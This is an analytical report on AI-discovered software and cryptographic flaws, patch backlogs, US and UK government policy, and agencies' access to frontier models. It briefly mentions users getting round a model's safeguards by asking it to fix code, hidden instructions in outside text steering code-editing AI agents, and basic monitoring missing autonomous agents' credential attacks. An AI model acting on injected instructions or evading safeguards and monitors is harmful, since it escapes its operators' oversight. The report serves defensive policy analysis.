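Over five months, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Each week, maintainers received about 149 reports and patched about 23 flaws. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the existing reports, even if no more arrived. The dashboard counts a flaw as patched once a fix is published, but many users may not have installed it.

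Some of the delay is on Anthropic's side. By November its reviewers had examined 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94.2%, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 flaws through this route. It sent maintainers another 3,225 without an independent check. This saves reviewers' time but leaves maintainers to sort out the mistakes.

Security writers have criticised these numbers since the spring. Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) called the project's record "a staggering failure". VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's separate public ledger, only 15 more than in September.

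The ledger probably misses many repairs. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches in September and 629 in November, an increase of about 200, compared with 15 in the ledger. VulnCheck's list of published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic has 442 entries, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. But even the higher figure is small compared with the number of flaws found.

VulnCheck's count of duplicates is more worrying for defenders. The ledger listed 2 duplicates in September and 1,670 in November, when they made up more than a fifth of its entries. VulnCheck takes this to mean that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. If so, attackers with good tools can presumably find them too.

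The severity ratings are another weak point, because a model that marks nearly everything as urgent gives overworked maintainers little help in choosing what to fix first. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws. Maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, rated six as low severity, and had not yet decided on the other nine.

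### How quickly attackers exploit flaws

In March the security company Mandiant said that attackers began exploiting flaws an average of seven days before vendors released patches, according to Cybersecurity Dive. However, an average like this covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and a few zero-days that they used for months could account for much of it.

Attackers never use most flaws. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for only 2 of the 442 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and argues that the "danger narrative" about Mythos doesn't add up. The low count is reasonable evidence that criminals have not rushed to use these flaws. But many of the flaws became public only recently, and their use by spies might go unnoticed.

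The two figures are compatible. Attackers ignore nearly all new flaws but exploit the few useful ones very quickly, so a defender who patches everything at the same pace will be too slow on those few.

### The fall from 38% to 26%

According to Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, organisations fixed 26% of critical flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. This widely repeated figure covers only flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. CyberScoop reports that Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and that their median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) explains that the security company Qualys contributed its analysis of more than a billion repair records.

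The remaining 74% of the flaws consisted of 58% that organisations partly repaired and 16% that they left untouched, according to Blizine (2026). A partial repair can still leave an intruder a way in, since one unpatched machine may be enough.

A typical organisation seems to have fully repaired about as many flaws as before, but from a longer list. The median organisation had 11 flaws from the catalogue to patch the year before, and CPO Magazine reports that the number rose by half. Since 38% of 11 is about four, and so is 26% of 16 or 17, the number of full repairs barely changed. This estimate is rough because it applies an overall rate to a median organisation. Security Point Break (2026) reports totals that fit the same pattern, with proactive repairs rising about 30%, to 63.7 million, while flaw instances rose 78%, to 527 million.

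Verizon's data shows that repair was already falling behind before Mythos and later models arrived. The data ended in October 2025, so it doesn't show those models' effect. Repair was also becoming more important, because in the same data, exploiting vulnerabilities overtook stolen passwords as attackers' most common way in, for the first time in the report's 19 years (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026).

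### CISA's deadlines for civilian agencies

On 10 June 2026, CISA told civilian agencies to repair the most dangerous flaws faster and let the others wait. CISA (2026) said that AI might further shorten the time between the release of a patch and its exploitation. Its Binding Operational Directive 26-04 sets the deadline for each flaw by four questions:

- Is the machine exposed to the public internet?
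- Is the flaw in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the exploit?
- Would the exploit give the attacker total control of the machine, or only partial control?

Depending on the answers, an agency has 3, 14 or 60 days to repair a flaw, or can defer the repair. Inside Privacy explains that a deferred flaw can wait until the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency has 3 days and must check for signs that an intruder got in before the patch, which is called "forensic triage".

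CISA's guidance on the triage gives an agency two hours after a flaw appears in the catalogue to work out whether the shortest deadline applies. The agency should collect evidence and install critical patches within 24 hours, analyse the evidence over the next day, and finish its report within 72 hours. It has to collect the evidence before patching, because restarting a machine to install a patch can erase what was in its memory.

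Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the deadlines, so it is too early to judge compliance. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the deadlines as "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It notes that agencies may struggle to verify whether an exploit can be automated, and criticises the guidance for not covering flaws that have no patch or that attackers are using before CISA lists them. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) also calls the timelines aggressive.

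The three-day deadline, which is short compared with Verizon's median of 43 days, applies only to flaws that meet every criterion. An agency can take a machine off the internet so that its flaws no longer meet the first criterion, internet exposure. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* estimates that this moves 76.7% of a machine's flaws to longer deadlines. Tenable has an interest in this conclusion because it sells tools for finding exposed machines, but disconnecting a machine is often quicker than patching it.

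### Rules for national security systems

The directive does not apply to national security systems. CISA says that none of its directives do. They also exclude certain Pentagon and intelligence agency systems.

No published equivalent appears to set repair deadlines for every national security system. According to the White House, the Committee on National Security Systems can issue binding directives to all owners and operators of these systems under the June presidential memorandum. The committee may have set deadlines in an unpublished document. The Pentagon has long sent its own units vulnerability alerts with deadlines, but those don't bind a civilian department that runs a classified network, such as the State Department.

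Copying Directive 26-04 would not solve the problem. On an isolated network, the answer to the first question would be "no" for nearly every machine, so few flaws would get the shortest deadline. Those deadlines make sense if the main danger is a remote criminal, but not if it is a foreign intelligence service with an insider or an infected update. A version for classified networks would need to replace that question with one about whether an intruder could reach the machine from an ordinary user's account, a removable drive or a cross-domain gateway. The question about known exploitation would also be less useful, because the most skilled spies try to exploit flaws undetected.

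### Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse

National security systems use many commercial and open-source products, so they also depend on how well the wider software industry handles vulnerability reports. The administration is trying to help with Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that a June executive order called for and the White House launched on 14 July. The law firm Steptoe lists Gold Eagle's members as the National Cyber Director and the heads of the Treasury, the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the NSA and CISA.

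A company or researcher submits a report through VINCE, a system at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Software removes duplicates, analyses the reports and ranks them. Analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center, which has handled vulnerability reports for decades, can then raise the important ones with the makers of the affected software. Gold Eagle is also meant to stop organisations from scanning the same code twice, and to tell operators which patches to install first. Participation is voluntary, and nobody is required to report vulnerabilities (K&L Gates, 2026).

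Little is known about what the Gold Eagle clearinghouse has achieved. At the launch, The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) announced that it had already begun to receive and prioritise vulnerabilities. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that its value was still unclear. The government does not seem to have published how many flaws the clearinghouse has handled or how many repairs it has led to. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, a security firm, urged officials to record a baseline at the start, "or nobody will ever know if this helped".

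Alex Stamos, who organised the June letter on access to Mythos, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was already doing the job well. He argued that if the government wanted a role, it should restaff CISA, the agency Congress had assigned to do this work. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the software company Chainguard have each started their own coordination projects. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, doubted that anyone would report to Gold Eagle first, but thought it could be useful for flaws that need national coordination. He also said the government has an important role in telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it. An intelligence agency may know which products foreign hackers are targeting, and a private project could not easily learn this.

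Moussouris also objected that CERT has too few analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. She said the database would be "a juicy target" for foreign hackers because it would list many unpatched flaws in one place. This is a serious risk for classified networks, since a spy who stole the list would learn about flaws in products those networks use. She still thought a well-run clearinghouse would be valuable if it checked reports, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected.

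Critics also questioned why the Treasury leads the project, since it has little experience of coordinating vulnerability reports. One reason is that large banks were among the first users of Mythos. CISA says it helps run the clearinghouse. For national security systems, the Pentagon's and the NSA's membership probably matters more than which agency leads, because they can pass on warnings about products that civilian systems also use. Gold Eagle will presumably do much less for custom military code, because its owners are unlikely to describe it in an unclassified database.

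### Why repairs take longer on classified and weapon systems

An office computer can install a patch over the internet the day it is released, but staff have to check a patch for an isolated network and carry it across. Many organisations would do this in batches, so a patch that just misses one batch has to wait for the next.

The operator may then need approval, because a large change can reopen the system's authorisation. Even a small patch may need tests on a copy of the system, which can be hard to arrange if the system includes custom equipment and few sets exist.

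Some systems have no supplier to write a patch. In 2015 the US Navy paid Microsoft about $9 million to keep supplying security fixes for Windows XP and other old products, because important Navy systems still used them after normal support had ended. This was possible because Microsoft still existed and knew the code. If the maker of a custom controller has closed, the operator may have only the compiled program and not its source code. A frontier model might help engineers understand the program and write a replacement, but the engineers would still have to prove that the new version was safe.

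Commanders also need their systems to be available. A ship at sea can't easily go without its combat system for a day of updates, and an air defence crew may have no quiet period in which to install them.

These waits limit how much AI can help. Suppose a patch takes the following path onto a classified network:

| Step | Average time |
|---|---|
| Wait for the next monthly batch | 15 days |
| Check the files and carry them across | 3 days |
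| Test on a copy of the system | 14 days |
| Get the change approved | 14 days |
| Wait for the next quarterly maintenance window | 45 days |
| Total | 91 days |

If AI cut the testing from 14 days to 2, the total would fall to 79 days. Moving from quarterly to monthly maintenance windows would cut it to 61 days without any AI. Patching on a network like this therefore cannot meet Katherine Sutton's goal of responding in minutes or seconds, though defenders might still isolate a machine that quickly.

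### Working through a growing backlog

Staff who can't repair every flaw can still lower the risk by repairing the dangerous ones first. Suppose a classified network has 1,000 known flaws, of which 100 are dangerous, meaning an intruder on the network could reach and use them. Scans find another 100 flaws each month, including 10 dangerous ones, and the staff can repair 60 a month. After a year the backlog will grow to 1,480, whatever order they work in.

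If the staff repair flaws in random order, 148 dangerous flaws will remain at the end of the year, a tenth of the backlog. Suppose instead that they rank the flaws first, and that the ranking marks 80% of the dangerous ones as urgent, along with 20% of the harmless ones. The urgent list starts with 260 flaws and gains 26 a month, so the staff clear it in about eight months and then keep up with it. Only about 40 dangerous flaws remain at the end of the year, all of them wrongly ranked as not urgent.

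The effect on risk depends on the attacker. The last two columns of the table show the chance that an attacker finds and uses at least one dangerous flaw, assuming a 1% chance per flaw for a weaker attacker and 5% for a stronger one.

| | Backlog | Dangerous flaws | Weaker intruder succeeds | Stronger intruder succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 1,000 | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| After a year, random order | 1,480 | 148 | 77% | Over 99% |
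| After a year, ranked | 1,480 | 40 | 33% | 87% |

Ranking flaws roughly halves the weaker intruder's chance of breaking in over the year, although the backlog grows by almost half. It helps much less against the stronger intruder, who needs only one of the 40 flaws that remain. If adversaries' models improve during the repairs, a network could be in more danger than before even after defenders remove most of its dangerous flaws.

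Ranking also stops working well if the urgent list grows faster than the staff can repair it. Suppose better models triple the rate of discovery, to 300 flaws a month, while everything else stays the same. The urgent list then gains 78 flaws a month, but the staff can repair only 60. After a year there would be about 239 dangerous flaws, compared with 388 if the staff repaired flaws in random order. If the ranking wrongly marked only 5% of the harmless flaws as urgent, the staff could keep up with the urgent list, and about 89 dangerous flaws would remain. Claude's habit of overrating severity would therefore leave many more dangerous flaws unrepaired on this network.

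The staff could also put flaws out of reach without repairing them. In the original example, if disconnecting one little-used service made half of the last 40 dangerous flaws unreachable, the stronger intruder's chance would fall from 87% to 64%, and the weaker one's from 33% to 18%.

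## What government defenders gain from the models, and whether they can get them

To find the flaws in its own systems before attackers do, an agency needs a good model, permission to use it on sensitive code, and staff who can act on the results. British agencies have published the clearest accounts of how much the models help. American agencies have published almost nothing about their results, but reporters closely followed their 2026 struggle over access to one company's models.

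### Two British searches

In 2026 UK AISI spent two weeks looking for faults in the cloud platform its researchers work on. According to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the engineers used a staging copy with the same defences as the live platform but no real data. They assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access, so the exercise is a fair model of an insider attack.

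They tried three methods. In the first, a model read the source code and reported flaws. This method was the easiest to set up and produced the most "high" and "critical" reports, but an engineer who knew the code found that many of the reported flaws were less serious than rated or impossible to exploit, and some were deliberate design choices. Only the most experienced engineers could sort the good reports from the bad, so this method took the most staff time.

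In the second method an autonomous agent probed the running system, and in the third a security researcher directed the model and approved each action. Both methods found a misconfiguration that let an ordinary user reach other users' data. Exploiting it took five steps, and the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

*When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), describes a second, larger trial in which staff from nine government organisations scanned their public code with frontier models in weekly sessions. GC3 is a partnership between the NCSC and Britain's science and technology department.

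| | AISI | GC3 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Staging copy of a cloud platform | Public code from nine organisations |
| Duration | Two weeks | One month |
| Findings | Several real faults, including the five-step route | 407, including critical weaknesses |
| Cost of tokens | Under £1,000, of which the five-step route took under £150 | £13,000 |
| False alarms | Many from source code, but no rate given | No rate given |
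| Staff time | No figure given | No figure given |
| Repairs | Faults fixed | All critical weaknesses fixed |

GC3's 407 findings cost about £32 each in tokens. Staff already knew about some of them and had other controls in place, so fewer than 407 were new dangers. GC3 found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of them.

The missing staff hours matter more than the price of tokens. Suppose an engineer who costs £60 an hour needs two hours to check each finding. Checking all 407 would cost about £49,000, nearly four times as much as the model, and take one person about five months. False reports would add to that.

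The GC3 teams used models to reduce this work. One team passed each repository through six AI agents in turn, each of which challenged the one before, and a person then checked the remaining findings. One agent downgraded a finding after discovering that a backup mechanism was in place. GC3 concluded that the design of such a process mattered more than the choice of model, and that many models at or near the frontier scan code about equally well. AISI likewise found that every model it tried turned up something worth fixing.

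These results support the claim that defenders can use the models to find flaws, but weaken the claim that lack of access to the best model holds them back. For ordinary code, a shortage of experienced reviewers seems to be the bigger problem. The best models may still matter for flaws like the five-step route, the kind a skilled intruder would value most.

Neither trial had a control group, so nobody knows what the same staff would have found in the same time without AI. Both trials also involved AISI, so they are not fully independent. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said government teams were finding vulnerabilities that "would have taken weeks or months to find", according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, but that is an expert's impression rather than a measurement.

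For national security systems, the larger gap is that the teams scanned only public code. GC3 started with this code because departments had already checked it before publication and could send it to AI companies with little further review. They couldn't do that with the source code of a classified system. GC3 plans to include closed-source code in its second phase.

### What American agencies have disclosed

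The NSA tested Mythos Preview on Microsoft software in the spring and was impressed by its speed, according to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*. The officials involved did not say what the model had found or whether the NSA already knew about it. The agency has its own experts looking for flaws in the same products, so a model that finds only the flaws they already know about adds little.

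Satter reported for Reuters on 6 July that CISA has used Mythos to scan the government's code repositories. CPO Magazine's *Inside Sources Claim CISA is Using Mythos to Find Security Vulnerabilities* adds that a CISA team that tests other agencies' defences did the scanning and found a "large number" of vulnerabilities. Bronwen Aker of Black Hills Information Security complained to the magazine that outsiders did not know whether government programmers or contractors wrote the code. A flaw in a contractor's product could affect many more systems, including classified ones.

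Neither agency has published the number of flaws confirmed, the number repaired or the false-alarm rate. The best American evidence on sensitive systems is still the disputed account of Mythos's tests on classified networks.

### Detection and response

AISI's exercise also tested alerting systems. A basic commercial system flagged none of the autonomous agents' actions. A more advanced one, with sensors on the machines, detected some of the aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to take on other accounts' credentials. An agency with only a basic system might therefore miss an AI intruder, even one that makes little effort to hide.

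But this was a test of conventional monitoring, so it doesn't show how well a frontier model would monitor the logs. David Imbordino, the NSA's cybersecurity director, told a conference in September that the agency was looking at how AI could help it "triage so much more", DiMolfetta reported. He was describing plans, and no government appears to have published measured results for frontier models in detection.

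Detection is difficult because intrusions are rare compared with normal activity. Suppose a network logs a million events a day, ten of which belong to an intruder. A model that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one normal event in 1,000 would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, analysts would spend more than 80 hours a day checking them. If a second model could dismiss 95% of the false alarms and keep eight of the nine real ones, the work would fall to about five hours. The second model could do this only if it didn't make the same mistakes as the first.

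Even excellent models would need some human checking. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said people would always have to "double-, triple-check" the models' output to make sure it complies with surveillance law.

### How agencies gained and lost Mythos

The access dispute began over military use. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In February 2026, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused.

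On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Claude a supply chain risk, a label that in effect bars a product from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts.

By mid-April the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos Preview anyway. CISA didn't have it, Axios reported, even though banks and power companies look to CISA for advice on what to fix first. The White House was then negotiating wider government access. Even officials who disliked Anthropic conceded that its tools could help national security, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

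CISA got Mythos Preview around 10 June. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reports that the White House had not yet told the agency how to use it, although officials had discussed having CISA coordinate scans across the civilian government. CISA was also short of people to check and act on the results. It had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), though its acting director planned to hire again.

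On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to make sure it complied. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials were worried that users could get round Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

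Anthropic argued that the technique was too narrow to justify a recall, and that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. It had a large commercial interest in this argument, but the outside experts who wrote to the government in June judged the technique similarly. Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Officials may have had evidence they could not share, although they have not said so publicly.

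Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. They conclude that allies should negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a fallback, since few countries could afford to train a frontier model. The fallback would probably be a Chinese model, which could be awkward for a defence ministry.

Parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 as well. Defense One reported that the agency told some analysts about the loss a week after the directive, and that it might still be able to use earlier versions. The official who spoke to Joshi of The Economist said the NSA's red teams, which had Mythos through Project Glasswing, had lost it altogether. That account is hard to reconcile with the directive, which did not cover Mythos Preview.

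The administration lifted the controls on 30 June. The 18-day interruption probably delayed few repairs on networks that install patches every quarter. The more lasting harm is that a security team can't safely depend on a tool it may suddenly lose.

### The position in December

Courts have ruled differently on the two legal designations the Pentagon had relied on. In August a federal judge in California found that one was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a national security risk.

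Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the ruling gives the Pentagon's head "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court does not appear to have decided on the request by early December, so the upheld designation still stands.

In practice, the ban has exceptions. The NSA has arrangements that let it keep using Mythos experimentally, and CISA has had Mythos Preview since June. Agencies can also use other companies' models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, which became available to federal customers in August, a month after their public release. The government as a whole therefore has access to capable models, but a military unit outside the NSA may be unable to use Mythos, which NSA officials consider especially useful.

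### The classified benchmark and early access

Before June, the administration debated whether the Commerce Department or the intelligence agencies should test new models. Commerce's CAISI already had agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Representative Himes said it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools (Defense One, 2026).

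President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the NSA the central role. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

The rest is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model.

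Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, wrote that developers can decline the program but not the designation, as quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). He objected that the NSA decides the designation using a benchmark that a company can't see or contest. The order attaches no penalty to the designation, though customers or later regulators might.

Keeping such a benchmark secret prevents developers from training their models on the answers and adversaries from learning which kinds of system the models can break into. But it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold makes sense. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) mentions reports that officials had also told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. CAISI did publish its joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 the following month, so any such restriction was incomplete.

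The White House told developers in August that the programme would not cover open-weight models, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Chinese developers were unlikely to volunteer their models, so the exclusion mainly affects American developers. The gap is still odd, because developers cannot withdraw published weights, as they can a closed model, if testers find a problem after release.

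Kosiba said in August that the NSA wanted access to "all the models", but he didn't name any company that had provided an unreleased one. DiMolfetta points out that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy inside a government facility, or testing a model against classified networks. Only the last two would help much in finding flaws in classified systems.

### What 30 days can achieve

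In 30 days, the NSA could measure a model's abilities, run it on the most important code, and warn suppliers about the flaws it found. GC3's trial suggests that nine organisations can search a lot of code in a month. Operators could also disconnect exposed services and remove old accounts, but they could not install most of the resulting patches on classified networks in that time.

Suppose the agency spends 10 days scanning and 10 days checking the results. If each patch then takes 91 days to reach the classified network, as in the earlier example, the repairs finish on day 111. Even if the developer releases the model on day 30, criminals and smaller states would not have its abilities without safeguards until an open-weight model matched it. If that took another four months, until about day 150, the agency would finish more than a month earlier. If the supplier first needed 60 days to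 write the patch, the agency would finish about three weeks too late.

Early access is therefore most useful as a head start on repairs that continue long after the 30 days. It does not protect against a state that already has a comparable model. The tests may also miss abilities that a better harness later reveals.

Rushing repairs is also risky. Maintenance affecting PHP, a common programming language, caused the November outage of the NSA's classified internal network, and the agency closed its campus to most employees for an evening. Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, reported that nobody had said whether AI or a person found the vulnerability involved. A source insisted that the agency's classified work continued.

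### The costs of running models on secret networks

A separate June directive, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), covers how military and intelligence agencies adopt AI. According to the White House, agencies must quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors and build high-security computing centres to run them. In May, the Pentagon had already agreed with eight AI companies to put their models on its classified networks.

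Tokens for the British trials cost very little because the teams could use commercial services. A classified network needs its own computers, cleared staff to run them, and a developer willing to install its model there. Each new version also has to be moved across the air gap and reviewed. If models' cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated early in 2026, a three-month delay would leave defenders with a model whose horizon is about 36% shorter than the newest one's, and a six-month delay would leave them with one about 59% shorter.

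NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company or other entity can disable or change an AI system that military forces depend on without prior approval. This addresses a vendor's refusal, but not a government order like the one that led Anthropic to switch off its models in June. Having several suppliers is better protection against both. Cyber Command is building systems that let its operators swap one model for another, even an open-source Chinese one, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

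GC3's finding that many models scan code about equally well suggests that defenders would lose little by switching models for routine work. They would lose more on harder tasks, and staff would need to test their tools again with each model. Using more suppliers also means more companies whose staff and software an attacker could use to get in. In April, unauthorised users gained access to Mythos through a contractor, even though Anthropic had given the model to only a small group, according to OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026).

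AI agents can give attackers a way in. GC3 found a flaw in the automated software behind an important government service that let an outsider run code by posting a specially written comment. The outsider could then have stolen passwords and approved changes to the program. An AI agent that reads outside text and has permission to change code creates a similar risk, because the text may contain hidden instructions. Woodward and Rogoyski report growing evidence that attackers already plant malicious material in shared code, and that AI agents then spread it into other programs.

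An agent that scans a classified network also produces a list of the network's unrepaired flaws, which would tempt spies as much as Gold Eagle's database. Operators can limit these risks by giving the agent read-only access, storing its findings separately, and having a person approve any change. Each precaution takes staff time, which the British trials suggest is already scarcer than access to a good model.

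## AI discoveries in cryptography and the replacement of encryption

Patching, isolation and monitoring protect machines, but not messages that have left the building. Isolated networks in different cities usually have to exchange data over cables or satellite links that a foreign intelligence service may be able to tap, and only encryption keeps the data secret on the way. In late 2026, AI companies reported weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of that encryption.

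A weakness in an encryption algorithm affects every product that uses the algorithm, from web browsers to weapon electronics, even if the programmers made no mistakes. A software flaw affects one product and the maker can patch it, but the owners of products with a weak algorithm have to switch to a different one. The new algorithm protects only messages sent after the switch. Spies can record encrypted traffic and store it until somebody finds a way to read it, and NSA (2026) warned that adversaries are already doing this. A secret that must last 30 years is therefore already exposed if anyone will break its encryption in that time.

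Most of the concern is about public-key cryptography, which lets two parties who have never met agree on a secret key and lets a software maker sign an update so that a device can check its source. The common methods are RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on a different mathematical problem. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, though nobody is known to have built one. Post-quantum cryptography is designed to resist such machines, and NIST's main standards for it are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

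### The lattice results of 30 November

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to find a new attack that weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone could check the HAWK attack by running it for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result was harder to verify, because even a computer-checked proof is useful only if people have stated the theorem correctly.

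On 30 November Anthropic published a collection of results on lattices, two weeks after sharing it with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers. The most prominent is a quantum algorithm for attacking the kind of structured lattices that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use.

The result mainly concerns how the number of steps in an attack grows with n, the size of each structured component. Designers had expected that doubling n would roughly double the exponent, so that 2^100 steps became 2^200. With the new algorithm, the exponent grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of n. Doubling n from 256 to 512 therefore raises the exponent by only about 27%, so larger components add much less security than expected.

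The real standards keep n at 256 and add components to increase security. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the new attack requires vastly more computation than older attacks at the sizes people use. Even 2^1000 (about 10^301) quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions.

The panel expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether any improvement will threaten the post-quantum standards in practice. It recommended continuing the switch to those standards, because a far smaller quantum computer could break the older methods. NIST (2026) assessed the results Anthropic had reported and said it remained confident in its standards.

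CIRG also advised organisations to use the highest security level they can, which the rules for national security systems already require. Its advice to combine methods based on different mathematics is harder to reconcile with those rules, which rely on structured lattices for both key agreement and general signatures. A practical attack on structured lattices could therefore defeat both.

### The unpublished weaknesses in current encryption

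On 2 December the NSA told owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. In a joint statement with CISA and the White House's cyber office, the NSA added that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google and four other companies endorsed the guidance the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

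The agencies did not name the algorithms. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the warning to Anthropic's papers, which had come out two days earlier. A day later Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that the two were separate. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the discovery "is new, and that discovery is valid". The NCSC had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse would not say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

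On 5 December, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026) said that the two companies' researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. It also confirmed that the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

| | Lattice results | Unpublished weaknesses |
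|---|---|---|
| Found by | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| Affects | Mathematics behind the new standards | Some cryptography now in use |
| Made public | Full papers | No algorithms, methods or exact discovery dates |
| Needs a quantum computer | Yes, a very large one | Not disclosed |
| Official assessment | NIST remains confident in its standards | No immediate threat to the public |

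The weaknesses are probably in public-key methods, since the post-quantum standards replace those methods. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He based this on which algorithms the NSA wants operators to find. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less convinced. Earlier NSA guidance already required a larger curve, P-384, or RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the new advisory would probably list the same choices even if nobody had found a new attack.

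According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), Bruce Schneier heard a rumour that P-256, a common 256-bit elliptic curve, was broken, and he considers the source reliable. Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. These accounts make Valsorda's inference more likely but don't confirm it.

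Even if the rumour is true, "broken" could mean many things. The best publicly known attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps, and cryptographers may call a curve broken if a new attack takes far fewer. At a billion billion steps a second, an attack of 2^100 steps would take about 40,000 years per key, while one of 2^80 steps would take two weeks. Either would be consistent with there being no "immediate and widespread" threat, but an intelligence service would be willing to spend two weeks recovering an important key.

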